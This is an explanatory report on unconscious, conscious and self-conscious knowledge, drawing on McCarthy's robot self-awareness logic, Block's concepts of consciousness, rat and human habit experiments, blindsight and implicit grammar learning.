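# Unconscious, conscious and self-conscious knowledge in animals and machines

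## Three kinds of knowledge and what separates them

Unconscious, conscious and self-conscious knowledge are three ways in which a person, an animal or a machine can hold information that affects what it does. Unconscious knowledge changes its holder's behaviour, but the holder cannot observe having it. Conscious knowledge is knowledge that its holder can observe and then use to reason, choose or report. Self-conscious knowledge is conscious knowledge about what its holder is conscious of, such as knowing that one does not know a certain telephone number. Psychologists need distinctions like these to describe patients who respond to objects they deny seeing, and engineers need them to decide what a robot should be able to find out about its own memory.

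In this report, an "actor" is a person, an animal or a machine, and "knowledge" is any information an actor holds that can change what the actor does. This definition is broader than the ones philosophers usually use, because the information doesn't have to be justified or put into words. A telephone number that someone memorised years ago and has never dialled is knowledge, because it could still affect what they do. Rust on a robot's frame is not the robot's knowledge of its own age if nothing the robot does depends on the rust, even if an engineer could work out the age from it.

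### The battery robot

Suppose a delivery robot has a circuit that turns it toward its charger whenever the battery's voltage falls below a set level. The robot has information about its battery, which an experimenter can show by changing the voltage and watching the robot change course. But this knowledge is unconscious, because the robot can use the information only to steer toward the charger. It can't use it to plan a way around a parcel blocking its path, so it pushes against the parcel, and it can't explain why it turned if somebody asks.

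If the robot also has a memory and a planning program, a sensor can put the sentence "the battery is low" into the memory. The planner can combine this with other facts there, such as that the third floor is twenty minutes away, that the battery will last fifteen, and that there is a socket in the lobby. It can then reorder the trip, drop a stop, or ask a person to carry the last parcel. Nobody built in a response to that particular combination of facts. This is conscious knowledge, and the test for it is whether the actor can use the information in ways for which nobody wired or trained it. A spoken report is convenient evidence, but the definition does not require one. The record does not have to be a sentence either. In *Todd Moody's Zombies*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1997) counted both propositions and images, remembered or current, of scenes, sounds and objects among the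 elements of consciousness.

Finally, let the robot hold the sentence "I would not notice a low battery, because the sensor is broken". The subject of this sentence is what would or would not turn up among the robot's conscious contents, so the knowledge is self-conscious. It also has a practical consequence, which is that the robot goes and checks. McCarthy wrote out nearly this case in logic in *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004). In lightly tidied notation, his two formulas are:

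Knows(Machine, ∀s′ (LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)

Knows(Machine, ¬∀s′ (LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)

Here s is the situation the machine is in and s′ stands for any situation. According to the first formula, the machine knows that it will be aware of a low battery whenever it has one. If it is not aware of a low battery, it can therefore infer that the battery is not low. According to the second, the machine knows that this does not always hold, perhaps because of a broken sensor. It can no longer make that inference and has to find out some other way, for instance by counting the hours since it last charged. McCarthy's second formula is weaker than the robot's sentence, since it allows that the machine will often notice, but it is still enough to justify a check. McCarthy thought that "I am aware that I am aware" had little use by itself, but that conditional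 sentences about what one would notice should be quite useful.

Psychologists have a test that fits this third case. Comstock (2019) describes type 1 tasks, in which a person or animal tells dense screens from sparse ones, and type 2 tasks, in which the subject assesses its own knowledge. A robot may be good at answering a type 1 question, such as "Is the battery low?", but very bad at answering a type 2 question, such as "Could you tell if it were?", or the reverse.

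A robot that knows its battery is low knows something about itself, but this is not self-conscious knowledge, because its subject is a piece of hardware rather than the robot's conscious contents. McCarthy classified the case differently. His slides *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?* (2004) list battery level as an easy form of self-awareness, and *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995) puts observing the power supply in the same list as observing whether one knows a telephone number. His reason was that awareness of being hot is much like awareness that the room is hot, and that while a person's boundary is the skin, a computer system's boundary may be somewhat arbitrary. Defining self-conscious knowledge by conscious contents avoids having to decide where the robot's body ends, but some cases remain hard. For example, McCarthy placed "the system is hungry" in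 a grey area between propositions about the world and propositions about the system's own thoughts.

### Observable to whom

The criterion that separates unconscious from conscious knowledge also comes from McCarthy. In an abstract dated from July 1995 to July 2002, McCarthy (1995) says that conscious knowledge and other conscious information differ from unconscious information in "being observable". He says that observing conscious information results in conscious knowledge about it, which he calls introspective knowledge. He seems to have added the criterion in revision. The preprint abstract of *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995) shares most of the later abstract's wording but lacks the sentence stating the criterion. It opens instead with consciousness of self, which for McCarthy means that a program holds facts of particular kinds about what its own mind is doing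 and what state it is in.

In the abstract, McCarthy distinguishes what is observable from what is not, and names what observation yields. In his 1997 text, he distinguishes basic consciousness, which is about the world, from consciousness of self. Together, these distinctions give three kinds of knowledge, but McCarthy does not combine them in either text.

"Observable" has to mean observable to the actor, because an engineer with the right tools can observe almost anything in a computer. Bryson (2009) used this fact against colleagues who had suggested that consciousness is a special sort of self-knowledge. Debugging software can report exactly which instruction a program is executing and which values are in its memory, so on that view programs would have plenty of self-knowledge. Her point works against a loose reading of McCarthy's criterion, but it has less force if the information must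 also be available to whatever in the program reasons and chooses. A programmer can learn the charger circuit's voltage from a screen without the robot learning it. McCarthy drew the same contrast for goals. A program may work through a stack of subgoals, always doing the top one, and still be unable to form a sentence about them. The stack is "not merely obeyable" only if the program can also observe it.

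### Block's distinction

Most of the philosophical argument about such cases uses Ned Block's terms. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) argued that "consciousness" is a mongrel concept, one word for several different things, and that people reason badly when they confuse them. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a state. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to it with examples such as seeing, hearing and having a pain. Access consciousness is availability for reasoning and for the rational guidance of speech and action. Monitoring consciousness is his collective term for inner perception of one's own states, internal scanning of them, and the thought that one is in them.

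Block changed the definition of access consciousness, which affects how it compares with McCarthy's criterion. In the 1995 wording, which Stoljar discusses in *In Praise of Poise*, a representation of the content has to be "poised" for use as a premise and for the rational control of action and speech. Because being poised is a standing readiness and an experience happens at a particular time, Block's revised text, *Some Concepts of Consciousness*, requires that the representation actually be broadcast for such use. McCarthy's criterion, observability, is a readiness, like being poised. If "the battery is low" sits in memory while the planner works on something else, the robot has conscious knowledge that its battery is low, but under the revised definition it has no access-conscious state with that content until the sentence comes into use.

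Despite that difference, conscious knowledge is close to access consciousness. Block's main example of information without access is blindsight. Blindsight patients have damage to the primary visual cortex and say that they see nothing in part of the visual field. If an experimenter flashes an "X" or an "O" there and asks them to choose between the two, they can often guess correctly. According to Block, the information affects the guess, but the patient cannot use it as a premise until he hears and believes his own answer. Block cites the psychologist Anthony Marcel's observation that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind field. The robot would be in a similar position if its sensor failed but its charger circuit, on a separate wire, kept working. It would head for the charger, but its planner would have no record of why.

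The boundary is probably not sharp. The philosopher Owen Flanagan proposed a broader definition of access, under which the blindsight patient's sensitivity to the stimulus already counts. Block replied that there is no right or wrong about the word, since access comes in degrees, and he distinguished poor, medium and high-quality access. A patient who must be prompted to guess has the poor kind. Information can also cross the boundary. In *Evidence against epiphenomenalism*, Block describes a study by Sergent and Poncet of a woman who could not recognise faces, though tests suggested that she had covert knowledge of them. She could not identify any of eight famous actors from their pictures. When the researchers told her that all eight had the same occupation, she worked out what it was and then achieved something like normal recognition.

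Self-conscious knowledge is narrower than monitoring consciousness. A laptop can scan its own disk, which is monitoring of a sort, but the disk is not a conscious content. Self-conscious knowledge also differs from what Block calls self-consciousness, which is having a concept of oneself and being able to use it to think about oneself. A robot could use such a concept to think "my left wheel is stuck" without knowing what it does and does not know.

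### Whether anything is felt

The three kinds classify knowledge by what it does and what it is about. They do not by themselves show whether anything is felt. Block illustrates this with an imaginary case he calls superblindsight. Suppose a blindsight patient learned to prompt himself, so that the thought "there is a horizontal line in my blind field" came to him the way some people just know the time. He could reason from the thought and act on it, so by the tests above he would have conscious knowledge of the line, yet he would insist that he did not see it. In Block's opposite case, a person deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside for some time. On Block's account, she experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon.

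The two cases show that inferring "the actor feels something" from "the actor can observe and use this" requires a further premise. Neither case proves that feeling and access ever actually separate. Block concedes that superblindsight apparently does not exist, and the drill example depends on trusting introspection about a noise the person had not noticed.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) hold that being conscious of something is the entry of information into a global workspace, a brain circuit that shares it flexibly among otherwise non-conscious processes, and "nothing more, nothing less". They conclude that a machine could mimic all of it. Block, by contrast, takes experience to be distinct from any functional property, so he would want to know more about the robot than what its planner can read. McCarthy did not try to settle the matter, but he remarked that if the believers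 in qualia (the felt qualities of experience) are right, robots apparently will not need qualia to behave in any way that humans do. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that we do not know whether AI systems are or will soon be conscious, and that we will not know before manufacturers have built thousands or millions of disputable cases. A robot that passes the test for self-conscious knowledge would be one of them.

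### A ladder or separate dimensions, and what does the deciding

Nearly all the evidence from people, animals and machines bears on two questions about the three kinds. One is whether they form a ladder. Minsky (2005), in *Part V. Levels of Mental Activities*, arranged mental activity in six levels, from lowest to highest: instinctive reactions, learned reactions, deliberation, reflective thinking, self-reflection and self-conscious reflection. If such a ladder is read strictly, an actor that has reached one level also has all the levels below it.

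Alternatively, the kinds could vary independently. The nearest established scheme is closer to this view. In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) label unconscious processing C0 and argue that the word "consciousness" conflates two types of computation. C1 is the selection of information for global broadcasting, which makes it available for computation and report. C2 is the self-monitoring of those computations, which leads to a subjective sense of certainty or error. They judged that the machines of 2017 mostly carried out C0. C1 resembles conscious knowledge. C2 overlaps with self-conscious knowledge but is not the same, because a system could in principle monitor and correct its own computations without forming a record it could reason about.

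By definition, self-conscious knowledge is a kind of conscious knowledge, so an actor that has it must have some conscious knowledge. But an actor can have self-conscious knowledge about a subject without having conscious knowledge of the subject itself. The robot with the broken sensor knows that the fault would keep it from noticing a low battery, but it cannot tell when the battery is low. There is also a dispute about whether conscious knowledge requires self-conscious knowledge, since higher-order theorists hold that a state is conscious only if the actor represents itself as being in it.

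The other question is which part of the actor information must reach. Knowledge is conscious if the actor can observe and use it, but information may reach some parts of an actor and not others. The relevant part seems to be the central decision mechanism, meaning whatever selects the whole actor's action when several are possible. Block assumes something similar, a central executive system that handles focal attention and its role in controlling action, reasoning and reporting. In his later text, content becomes access-conscious by reaching this executive. He warns against treating the executive as a consciousness module, however, because access consciousness depends on what the content can do once it arrives.

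The battery robot is a problem for any simple version of this account. Suppose the planner has chosen to finish the delivery, but the charger circuit turns the wheels anyway. If the circuit always wins, it determines what the whole robot does. The low voltage has then reached the mechanism that decides, even though the robot cannot reason about the voltage or report it. Block raised the same difficulty when the philosopher David Chalmers suggested defining access consciousness as direct availability for global control. Under that definition, Block objected, a slug would have access-conscious states merely because it has some machinery for controlling whatever resources it has. Either the central decision mechanism is more than whatever wins control of the body, or reaching it is not enough to make knowledge conscious.

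## Stimulus-response knowledge and other knowledge that goes unobserved

The phrase "unconscious stimulus-response knowledge" combines two properties, and an actor's knowledge can have either without the other. The battery robot's charger circuit happens to have both. Its knowledge is stimulus-response in form because the circuit links a situation (low voltage) to an action (turning toward the charger) without representing what the turn will achieve. It is unconscious because the robot's planner cannot access what the circuit responds to, or even the fact that it exists.

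Suppose an engineer adds a program that monitors the circuit and writes into the robot's memory "when my voltage falls below 11 volts, my wheels turn toward the charger". The circuit works as before, but the planner can now allow for the turn, for instance by having the robot set down a fragile parcel first. Or suppose the engineer leaves out the monitor and replaces the circuit with a sealed navigation chip, which simulates several routes to the charger, predicts how long each will take and steers the robot along the quickest. The chip's knowledge is mostly about outcomes, but the planner can't read any of it.

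People are often in the position of the robot with the monitor. A woman who has changed jobs may drive to her old office by mistake because she has turned the same way at a junction for years. Afterwards she knows about the habit and can stick a note on the dashboard. But she may have discovered it as a passenger would, by watching where the car went, so her knowledge of the habit doesn't prove that she can inspect the link between the junction and the turn.

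Robot designers can also combine habit and access. Kinouchi and Mackin (2018), in *A Basic Architecture of an Autonomous Adaptive System With Conscious-Like Function*, proposed a control system with two levels. The lower level produces habitual behaviour and contains what they call consciousness. After each decision, it reassembles the attributes of the object the robot dealt with and the value the robot assigned to it, and sends them to the other units for use in the next decision. Goal-directed behaviour requires the upper level. Kinouchi and Mackin chose this definition of consciousness, so their design isn't evidence of what a habitual animal is aware of. But the design is coherent, which would be impossible if habits were unconscious by definition.

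### Outcome devaluation in rats

To test whether an action depends on knowledge of its outcome, experimenters can change the outcome's value to the animal and see whether the action changes before the animal can learn anything new about the action. Psychologists call this outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson used it with hungry rats in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981).

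The rats first learned to press a lever for one type of food, and also received another type that did not depend on pressing. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated within each session. Adams and Dickinson then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food earned by pressing, and the control group an aversion to the free food. The standard method is to let a rat eat the food and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. If illness simply made rats sluggish, it should have affected both groups.

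Finally, the rats had the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls. In later tests, Adams and Dickinson confirmed that the control rats' aversion to the free food was about as strong, so a weaker aversion could not explain why they pressed more.

The result is informative only if the test is unrewarded. If food had arrived, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant, and even an animal with only stimulus-response links would have slowed down. Since no food arrived, the rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad.

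Adams then varied the amount of training, and in 1982 he reported that devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses but not in rats that had made 500. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* replots a similar experiment, in which rats had earned either 120 or 360 rewards before the devaluation. All the rats pressed less as the unrewarded test went on, but early in the test, the effect of devaluation depended on how much they had trained.

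The usual explanation is that, with long practice, a link from the situation to the action comes to control the lever press. The rat keeps pressing even though, as Bouton (2021) points out in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, it would reject the pellet if offered one. This shows that knowledge of the outcome isn't controlling the press, but the rat may still have that knowledge. Bouton reviews evidence that unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can make a habitual action goal-directed again, and he concludes that habit learning inhibits goal-direction without erasing it.

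It helps to use "habit" for the behaviour, which an experimenter can observe, and "stimulus-response knowledge" for its supposed cause. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* recommends removing stimulus-response links from the definition of habit, because including them makes habits harder to identify and commits researchers to a theory in advance.

### What a link stores

Computer scientists who study learning from reward have offered a more exact account of the overtrained rat. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe the standard version in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*. This version treats habits as "model-free" learning. A model-free learner chooses between actions by how much reward each has brought in the past, without a model of how the actions lead to their results.

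Let Q be the value that the rat has stored for pressing the lever, r the reward that a press brings, and a the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the stored value. After each press,

Q becomes Q + a(r − Q).

Suppose a is 0.1 and training has brought Q to 1. An experimenter now spoils the food in another cage. Q stays at 1 because the rat updates it only after pressing the lever. In the test, the first press brings no reward, so r is 0 and Q falls to 1 + 0.1(0 − 1) = 0.9. A second unrewarded press lowers Q to 0.81, and the seventh brings it below half its starting value.

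A control rat, whose earned food is still good, also gets nothing for pressing, so its Q would go through exactly the same values. A rat that relied on Q alone would therefore show no effect of devaluation at any point in the test. A rat that plans could instead multiply the probability that a press brings food by the food's current value. If the probability is 1 and the food has become worthless, the value of pressing is 0 before the rat touches the lever.

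Q is not quite stimulus-response knowledge in this report's sense. It contains no information about which food the lever produces, and news about the food can't change it, but it does summarise how good past outcomes were. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, argue that habits don't need even this. In their model, an action grows stronger simply because the animal takes it, whatever follows. A simple rule of this type would use a number H for the strength of the link between the lever and pressing:

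H becomes H + a(1 − H) when the rat presses, and H + a(0 − H) when it does something else.

If H is 0.9 before the test and the rat makes one unrewarded press, H rises to 0.91. The same press that weakens a stored value strengthens a strict link:

| What controls the press | After training | After the food is bad | After one unrewarded press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the food and its present worth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
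| Stored value Q | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Strict link H | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 |

An animal with only strict links would have no reason to stop an action that was no longer rewarded. In the model, a separate goal-directed system learns from reward, and the habit system learns from whatever the animal does, including actions the goal-directed system chose. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which one action is rewarded half the time and another never is, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon favours the newly rewarded action, but the habit system continues to favour the old one long after the swap. It changes only once the simulated animal is choosing the new action fairly consistently. How the two systems settle on a single action is a question about the central decision mechanism.

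Devaluation alone can't decide between Q and H, because spoiling the food changes neither number. Some evidence supports the strict link. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response independently of its value. Responses made more often were stronger habits at test, and this kind of habit showed little relation to measures that depend on value. Miller and colleagues add that model-free learning mostly engages the brain circuits that researchers have tied to goal-directed behaviour. However, *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* points out that in both accounts past rewards, rather than current goals and expected outcomes, govern what people do. Under a rule like H, past rewards do so only indirectly, because animals tend to repeat actions that have been rewarded.

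### Practice does not always produce a habit

Later experiments with rats have cast doubt on the simple rule suggested by the results with 100 and 500 presses, that actions start out goal-directed and turn into habits with repetition. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever only while a 30-second tone was on. Even after 66 sessions, in which presses had earned food about 1,054 times, the rats pressed less once they had an aversion to the food. With the usual method, in which pressing can earn food throughout a long session, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to produce a habit.

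The difference seems to depend on how predictable the reward is. When the rats could earn food during every tone, they formed a habit. When they could earn it during only half of the tones, their pressing stayed goal-directed, although both groups had the same number of rewarded presses. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is certain. If he is right, habits and inattention will often occur together, which may be why it seems natural to treat stimulus-response knowledge as unconscious. However, when the cue was the insertion of the lever into the chamber instead of a tone, rats formed habits whether or not the reward was certain, an exception Bouton says he doesn't fully understand.

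Dickinson had already argued in 1985 that an action becomes independent of its outcome when the animal stops experiencing the relation between them, rather than because of the amount of training as such. On his account, a rat early in training presses sometimes faster and sometimes slower, and notices that food comes faster or slower with it. Later it presses steadily, so it no longer experiences this relation. He cited evidence that even short training makes pressing independent of its outcome if the schedule makes reward depend only weakly on how fast the rat presses.

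Some animals instead become more sensitive to devaluation with training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats that had trained for 16 sessions pressed a lever less for a food after eating their fill of it, but rats that had trained for two or eight sessions did not. The insensitive rats had practised least, so repetition is unlikely to explain their behaviour. They may not yet have learned which food the lever produced. Whatever the explanation, indifference to devaluation is not sufficient evidence of a well-practised stimulus-response link.

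### Five attempts to give people habits

The effect of long training has been hard to produce in people. Before 2018, only one experiment had demonstrated it. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) trained people to press buttons for snacks and found that those who trained for three days were less sensitive to devaluation than those who trained for one. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five attempts of their own between 2011 and 2016, two of which were replications of Tricomi's experiment.

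The first experiment used electric shocks. A white square on the left of a screen signalled an upcoming shock to the left wrist, which people could prevent by pressing a left pedal in time. The right side worked the same way. After either 2 or 33 trials with each signal, the experimenters disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the participant that this wrist would receive no more shocks. Someone with a strong habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that side, but people reduced their pressing by 74% for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other. The amount of training made no significant difference to this pattern.

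The other experiments replaced the shocks with loud noises, coins or snacks. The table gives a Bayes factor for each, which is the probability of the data if training does not change sensitivity to devaluation, divided by their probability if it does. A value of 4 means the data are four times as likely if training makes no difference.

| Experiment | What people worked for | People | Shorter training | Longer training | Bayes factor against an effect of training |
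|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| 1B | Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Inconclusive, leaning slightly toward an effect |
| 2 | Coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | 4.04 |
| 3A | M&Ms and Fritos | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | 3.96 |
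| 3B | M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | 3.71 |

Even experiment 1B, the exception, did not show habits growing with practice. The group with the most training was, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than the group with 48 trials. The two shock and noise experiments give only weak evidence either way, and the other three give moderate evidence against an effect.

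People may still have stimulus-response links. In all five experiments, people made some responses for outcomes they no longer wanted, most often in the two with snacks. De Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy people may form these links but easily override them, or that the training was too short. In a diary study they cite, new habits took an average of 66 days to form, with a range of 18 to 254. They also note that Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy and possibly stressful brain scanner, which may have made strong habits form faster.

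The effect has mostly been hard to find in later work too. *The Degraded Contingency Test Fails to Detect Habit Induction in Humans*, a preprint, describes three preregistered experiments in which people practised one response four times as often as another. When the experimenters weakened the connection between response and outcome, the more practised response was no more habitual than the other. Another preprint, *Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications*, reports that training people on their phones, outside the laboratory, also had no clear effect on their sensitivity to devaluation.

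People's stimulus-response links may appear when they have too little time to override them. The preprint *Does Time Pressure Reveal Habits?* used a task in which people first practised one response to a stimulus and then had to give a different one. The old responses dominated when people had only 200 to 500 milliseconds to respond, and faded when they had more time. In outcome devaluation, by contrast, more time led to more habitual actions, possibly because people in a hurry tended to withhold responses.

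The experiments by de Wit and colleagues also bear on access. In the shock and noise experiments, every participant scored 100% on a questionnaire about which signal went with which pedal and which outcome. If any of them pressed the wrong pedal out of habit, they did so despite consciously knowing the arrangement. In the popcorn experiment, people with longer training agreed more strongly with the statement "I pressed without having to consciously remember to", although they were just as sensitive to devaluation as the others. This was one of four items, and the groups did not differ reliably on the whole scale, but the result fits the idea that an action can come to feel automatic while still depending on its outcome.

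*Two facets of automaticity* found a clearer separation between two things that people call automatic, fluency and habitual responding. It measured fluency by the speed and regularity of people's movements, and habitual responding by a devaluation test. People with more fluent movements were less habitual, and a preregistered replication found the same result. A pianist's fast, even scales are therefore poor evidence that she has stopped caring how they sound.

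### Words in the unattended ear

Evidence about access has to come from a different kind of experiment. The experimenter needs to show that some information affects a person's behaviour and that the person can't observe having it. The second is much harder to show.

*Is Human Information Processing Conscious?* (Velmans, 1991) reviews many experiments in which people hear a different message in each ear and repeat one aloud. They can usually report very little about the other message. In one experiment, people couldn't recall words played up to 35 times to the unattended ear, even though they knew the experimenter would ask about them. Yet when Corteen and Wood paired certain words with electric shocks and later played those words to the unattended ear, the sweat response in people's skin changed. It also changed for words with related meanings, so the response did not depend only on the words'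 sounds.

The psychologist Daniel Holender objected that people might have noticed the words briefly and then forgotten them. When Dawson and Schell warned people that they would have to name the shock words, people sometimes could. Corteen later accepted that momentary awareness was possible in his own experiment. Velmans replies that the warning made people divide their attention, so the two experiments are not strictly comparable. This is true, but it doesn't rule out Holender's explanation, because a person who can't report a word at the end of a session may still have been able to report it when it came.

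An experiment by Groeger is harder to explain in this way. People heard a sentence such as "She looked ---- in her new coat" in one ear and completed it with either "smug" or "cosy", while the word "snug" was played to the other ear. When "snug" was just loud enough to detect, people tended to choose "smug", which sounds like it. When it was quieter than that, they tended to choose "cosy", which has a similar meaning. If people had briefly been aware of the quieter word, we would expect it to have a weaker version of the louder word's effect, but it had a different effect. Still, as Velmans concedes, it is often hard to be certain in such experiments that people were unaware of the word.

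If Groeger was right, the information about "snug" was unconscious but was not stimulus-response knowledge. Nobody had trained the participants to say "cosy" on hearing "snug". The word's meaning affected how they completed a sentence they had presumably never heard before.

People can unconsciously use knowledge that they are able to observe, and this is easy to confuse with unconscious knowledge. Neely asked people to decide whether strings of letters were words, and told them that after the word "body" they should expect part of a building, such as "door". Sometimes "heart" came instead. If it came within 250 milliseconds, people recognised it about 40 milliseconds faster than normal, despite expecting something else. If it came after 750 milliseconds, they were about 40 milliseconds slower. The connection from "body" to "heart" was outside their control and took effect before their expectations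 did. The participants could not observe how this knowledge affected them in a quarter of a second, but the knowledge was conscious, because everybody knows that bodies have hearts and can say so.

### Blindsight

Blindsight patients, who guess correctly about things they deny seeing, provide the best-known evidence of knowledge without access. In 1974, Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described D.B., a patient who had lost part of his visual cortex to surgery. They asked him to point to where a light had flashed, to guess the direction of a line, and to tell an X from an O, all in his blind field. He did far better than chance and was surprised when they told him so.

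D.B. could point, name a letter or say which way a line ran, depending on what the experimenters asked, though they had not trained him to do any of it. This isn't stimulus-response knowledge in form, because the information could guide several different responses once somebody asked for one, which a fixed link from light to action would not allow. Monkeys with similar damage also respond to targets, though they cannot tell anyone whether they see them.

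In 2007, Persaud, McLeod and Cowey tried to measure access without relying on a patient's description of his experience. The patient G.Y. made judgements about stimuli in his blind field and bet a small or large amount on each one. He was right about 70% of the time, but he placed the large bet on only about half his correct judgements. He could have made more money if he had known when he was right. Critics replied that cautious people may bet low even when they have a fair idea of the answer.

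In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), the philosopher Ian Phillips argues that blindsight patients see consciously in the blind field, but very poorly and in an unusual way, and are reluctant to call it seeing. He uses signal detection theory, which separates how much information a person has from how much they require before they say "yes".

A made-up example shows how large the effect of caution can be. Suppose the evidence in a patient's visual system varies randomly around 0 when there is no light and around 1 when there is one, with a standard deviation of 1. A very cautious patient might say "I saw something" only when the evidence exceeds 2.5, so he would report about 7% of the lights. If the experimenter instead shows him two intervals, one with a light and one without, and makes him choose, he can pick the interval with more evidence and be right about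 76% of the time. He would seem to be guessing well about lights he doesn't see, although both answers are based on the same evidence.

Azzopardi and Cowey published an experiment in 1997 that provides an objection to this. If caution were the whole explanation, G.Y.'s sensitivity, calculated to remove the effect of caution, should have been the same whether he answered yes or no or chose between two intervals, but it was higher when he chose between intervals. Phillips answers that G.Y.'s standard for saying "yes" may have been unstable. In the made-up example, if the patient's standard shifted randomly from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, his apparent sensitivity in the yes-or-no task would fall from 1 to about 0.7. Choosing between two intervals needs no such standard, so his sensitivity there would stay at 1.

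Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied to Phillips the same year in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* They accept that his view offers another explanation of some studies, and that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli. But they argue that his view doesn't explain several key findings well when these are taken together. They also deny that a high standard always reflects a mere decision about what to report. The standard may be part of perception, so that evidence too weak to meet it never produces a conscious experience. On their view, a patient with some awareness can still have blindsight if awareness has suffered more than the ability to tell stimuli apart.

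This dispute is mainly about experience and bears less directly on access. Even if Phillips is right and D.B. faintly sees the X, he may still be unable to use it as a premise in his own planning until somebody makes him guess. A patient whose only problem is caution should be different. If someone paid him well for every light he reported and charged him little for false alarms, he should start reporting lights and acting on them without being prompted. Whether patients can learn to do this would therefore be better evidence about conscious knowledge, in this report's sense, than how they describe their vision.

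### Artificial grammars

Blindsight requires brain damage, but Arthur Reber argued in his 1967 paper *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars* that healthy people acquire unconscious knowledge too. He had people memorise strings of letters without telling them that a set of rules had produced the strings. The rules formed a small network in which each step from one point to another added a letter, so only some sequences were possible. Reber then told the participants that there were rules and asked them to sort new strings by whether they obeyed the rules.

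In experiments of this type, people typically sort about 60 to 70% of the strings correctly, where guessing would give 50%, but they usually can't state the rules. Reber concluded that they had learned the abstract structure of the grammar without knowing it. They had learned more than a set of stimulus-response links, because they applied their knowledge to strings they had never seen and in a task they had not practised.

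David Shanks and Mark St John challenged such conclusions in *Characteristics of Dissociable Human Learning Systems* (1994). They proposed two tests for any claim of unconscious learning. The information criterion requires experimenters to ask people about the same information that improved their performance. The sensitivity criterion requires that the questions be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. After reviewing several areas of research, they concluded that nobody had convincingly demonstrated unconscious learning.

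The information criterion is a serious problem for the grammar experiments. A participant may know nothing about Reber's network but remember that no string contained two Ps in a row. Suppose that half of the test strings break the rules, and that half of these contain a pair of letters that never occurred in training. Someone who rejects only the strings with a new pair will sort 75% correctly. If the experimenter asks only for the rules of the grammar, this person will seem to know nothing, even though their knowledge is conscious and they could easily have said which pairs looked wrong.

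The sensitivity criterion is harder to apply. Asking people to describe what they know may miss things that they are unsure of or can't put into words, so an experimenter might use a more sensitive test, such as showing them pairs of letters and asking which ones they had seen. But people could do well on this test by the same kind of guesswork that helped them sort the strings. A test that detects every trace of conscious knowledge may also detect unconscious knowledge, and then success on it doesn't prove that the knowledge was conscious. The same difficulty arises with blindsight, where a patient's correct guess doesn't prove that he consciously sees.

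In a 2005 paper, Zoltán Dienes and Ryan Scott distinguished knowing that a string of letters obeys the rules from knowing why it does. After each judgement, they asked participants whether they had guessed, followed an intuition, used a rule or remembered something. Someone who sorts strings well and says "intuition" may know, and be confident, that a string is right without knowing why. That judgement is conscious knowledge, since the person can report it and bet on it, but the knowledge of letter patterns behind it may be unconscious, much as people can tell that a sentence in their own language is ungrammatical without being able to name the rule it breaks.

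## Conscious knowledge as knowledge the actor can observe

Whether a blindsight patient or a grammar learner has unconscious knowledge depends on what it would take for that person to observe it. In his review of *Shadows of the Mind*, McCarthy gave an answer that an engineer could try to implement. The physicist Roger Penrose had claimed in the book that AI researchers had no idea how to make a program aware of anything.

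### A part of memory

To keep the discussion short, McCarthy assumed a robot whose knowledge consists entirely of sentences in mathematical logic. He called one part of its memory its consciousness. The robot can reason only with sentences in this part. Its conclusions go there too, and some older sentences move to the main memory to make room. The robot acts deliberately when it infers that it should do something, which can be a mental action such as fetching a sentence from the main memory.

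Sentences about the surroundings can arrive because the robot looked for something, or they can appear automatically, as when it notices who has come into the room. Sentences about the robot itself go to the same place. In his 2004 notes, McCarthy wrote that, for the time being, he didn't think self-observation needed a special mechanism.

McCarthy did not say how much the conscious part holds. If it holds three sentences, the battery robot might go through these steps:

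| What happens | In the conscious part afterwards | Drops into main memory |
|---|---|---|
| The robot sets off with a parcel | The lift is free. The parcel is for the third floor. | |
| A sensor adds a sentence | The lift is free. The parcel is for the third floor. The battery is low. | |
| The robot fetches a fact | The parcel is for the third floor. The battery is low. There is a socket in the lobby. | The lift is free. |
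| The robot draws a conclusion | The battery is low. There is a socket in the lobby. I should charge in the lobby first. | The parcel is for the third floor. |

By the last step, the parcel's destination has left the conscious part, but the robot still has it stored. Once the battery is full, the robot can fetch the sentence and resume the delivery.

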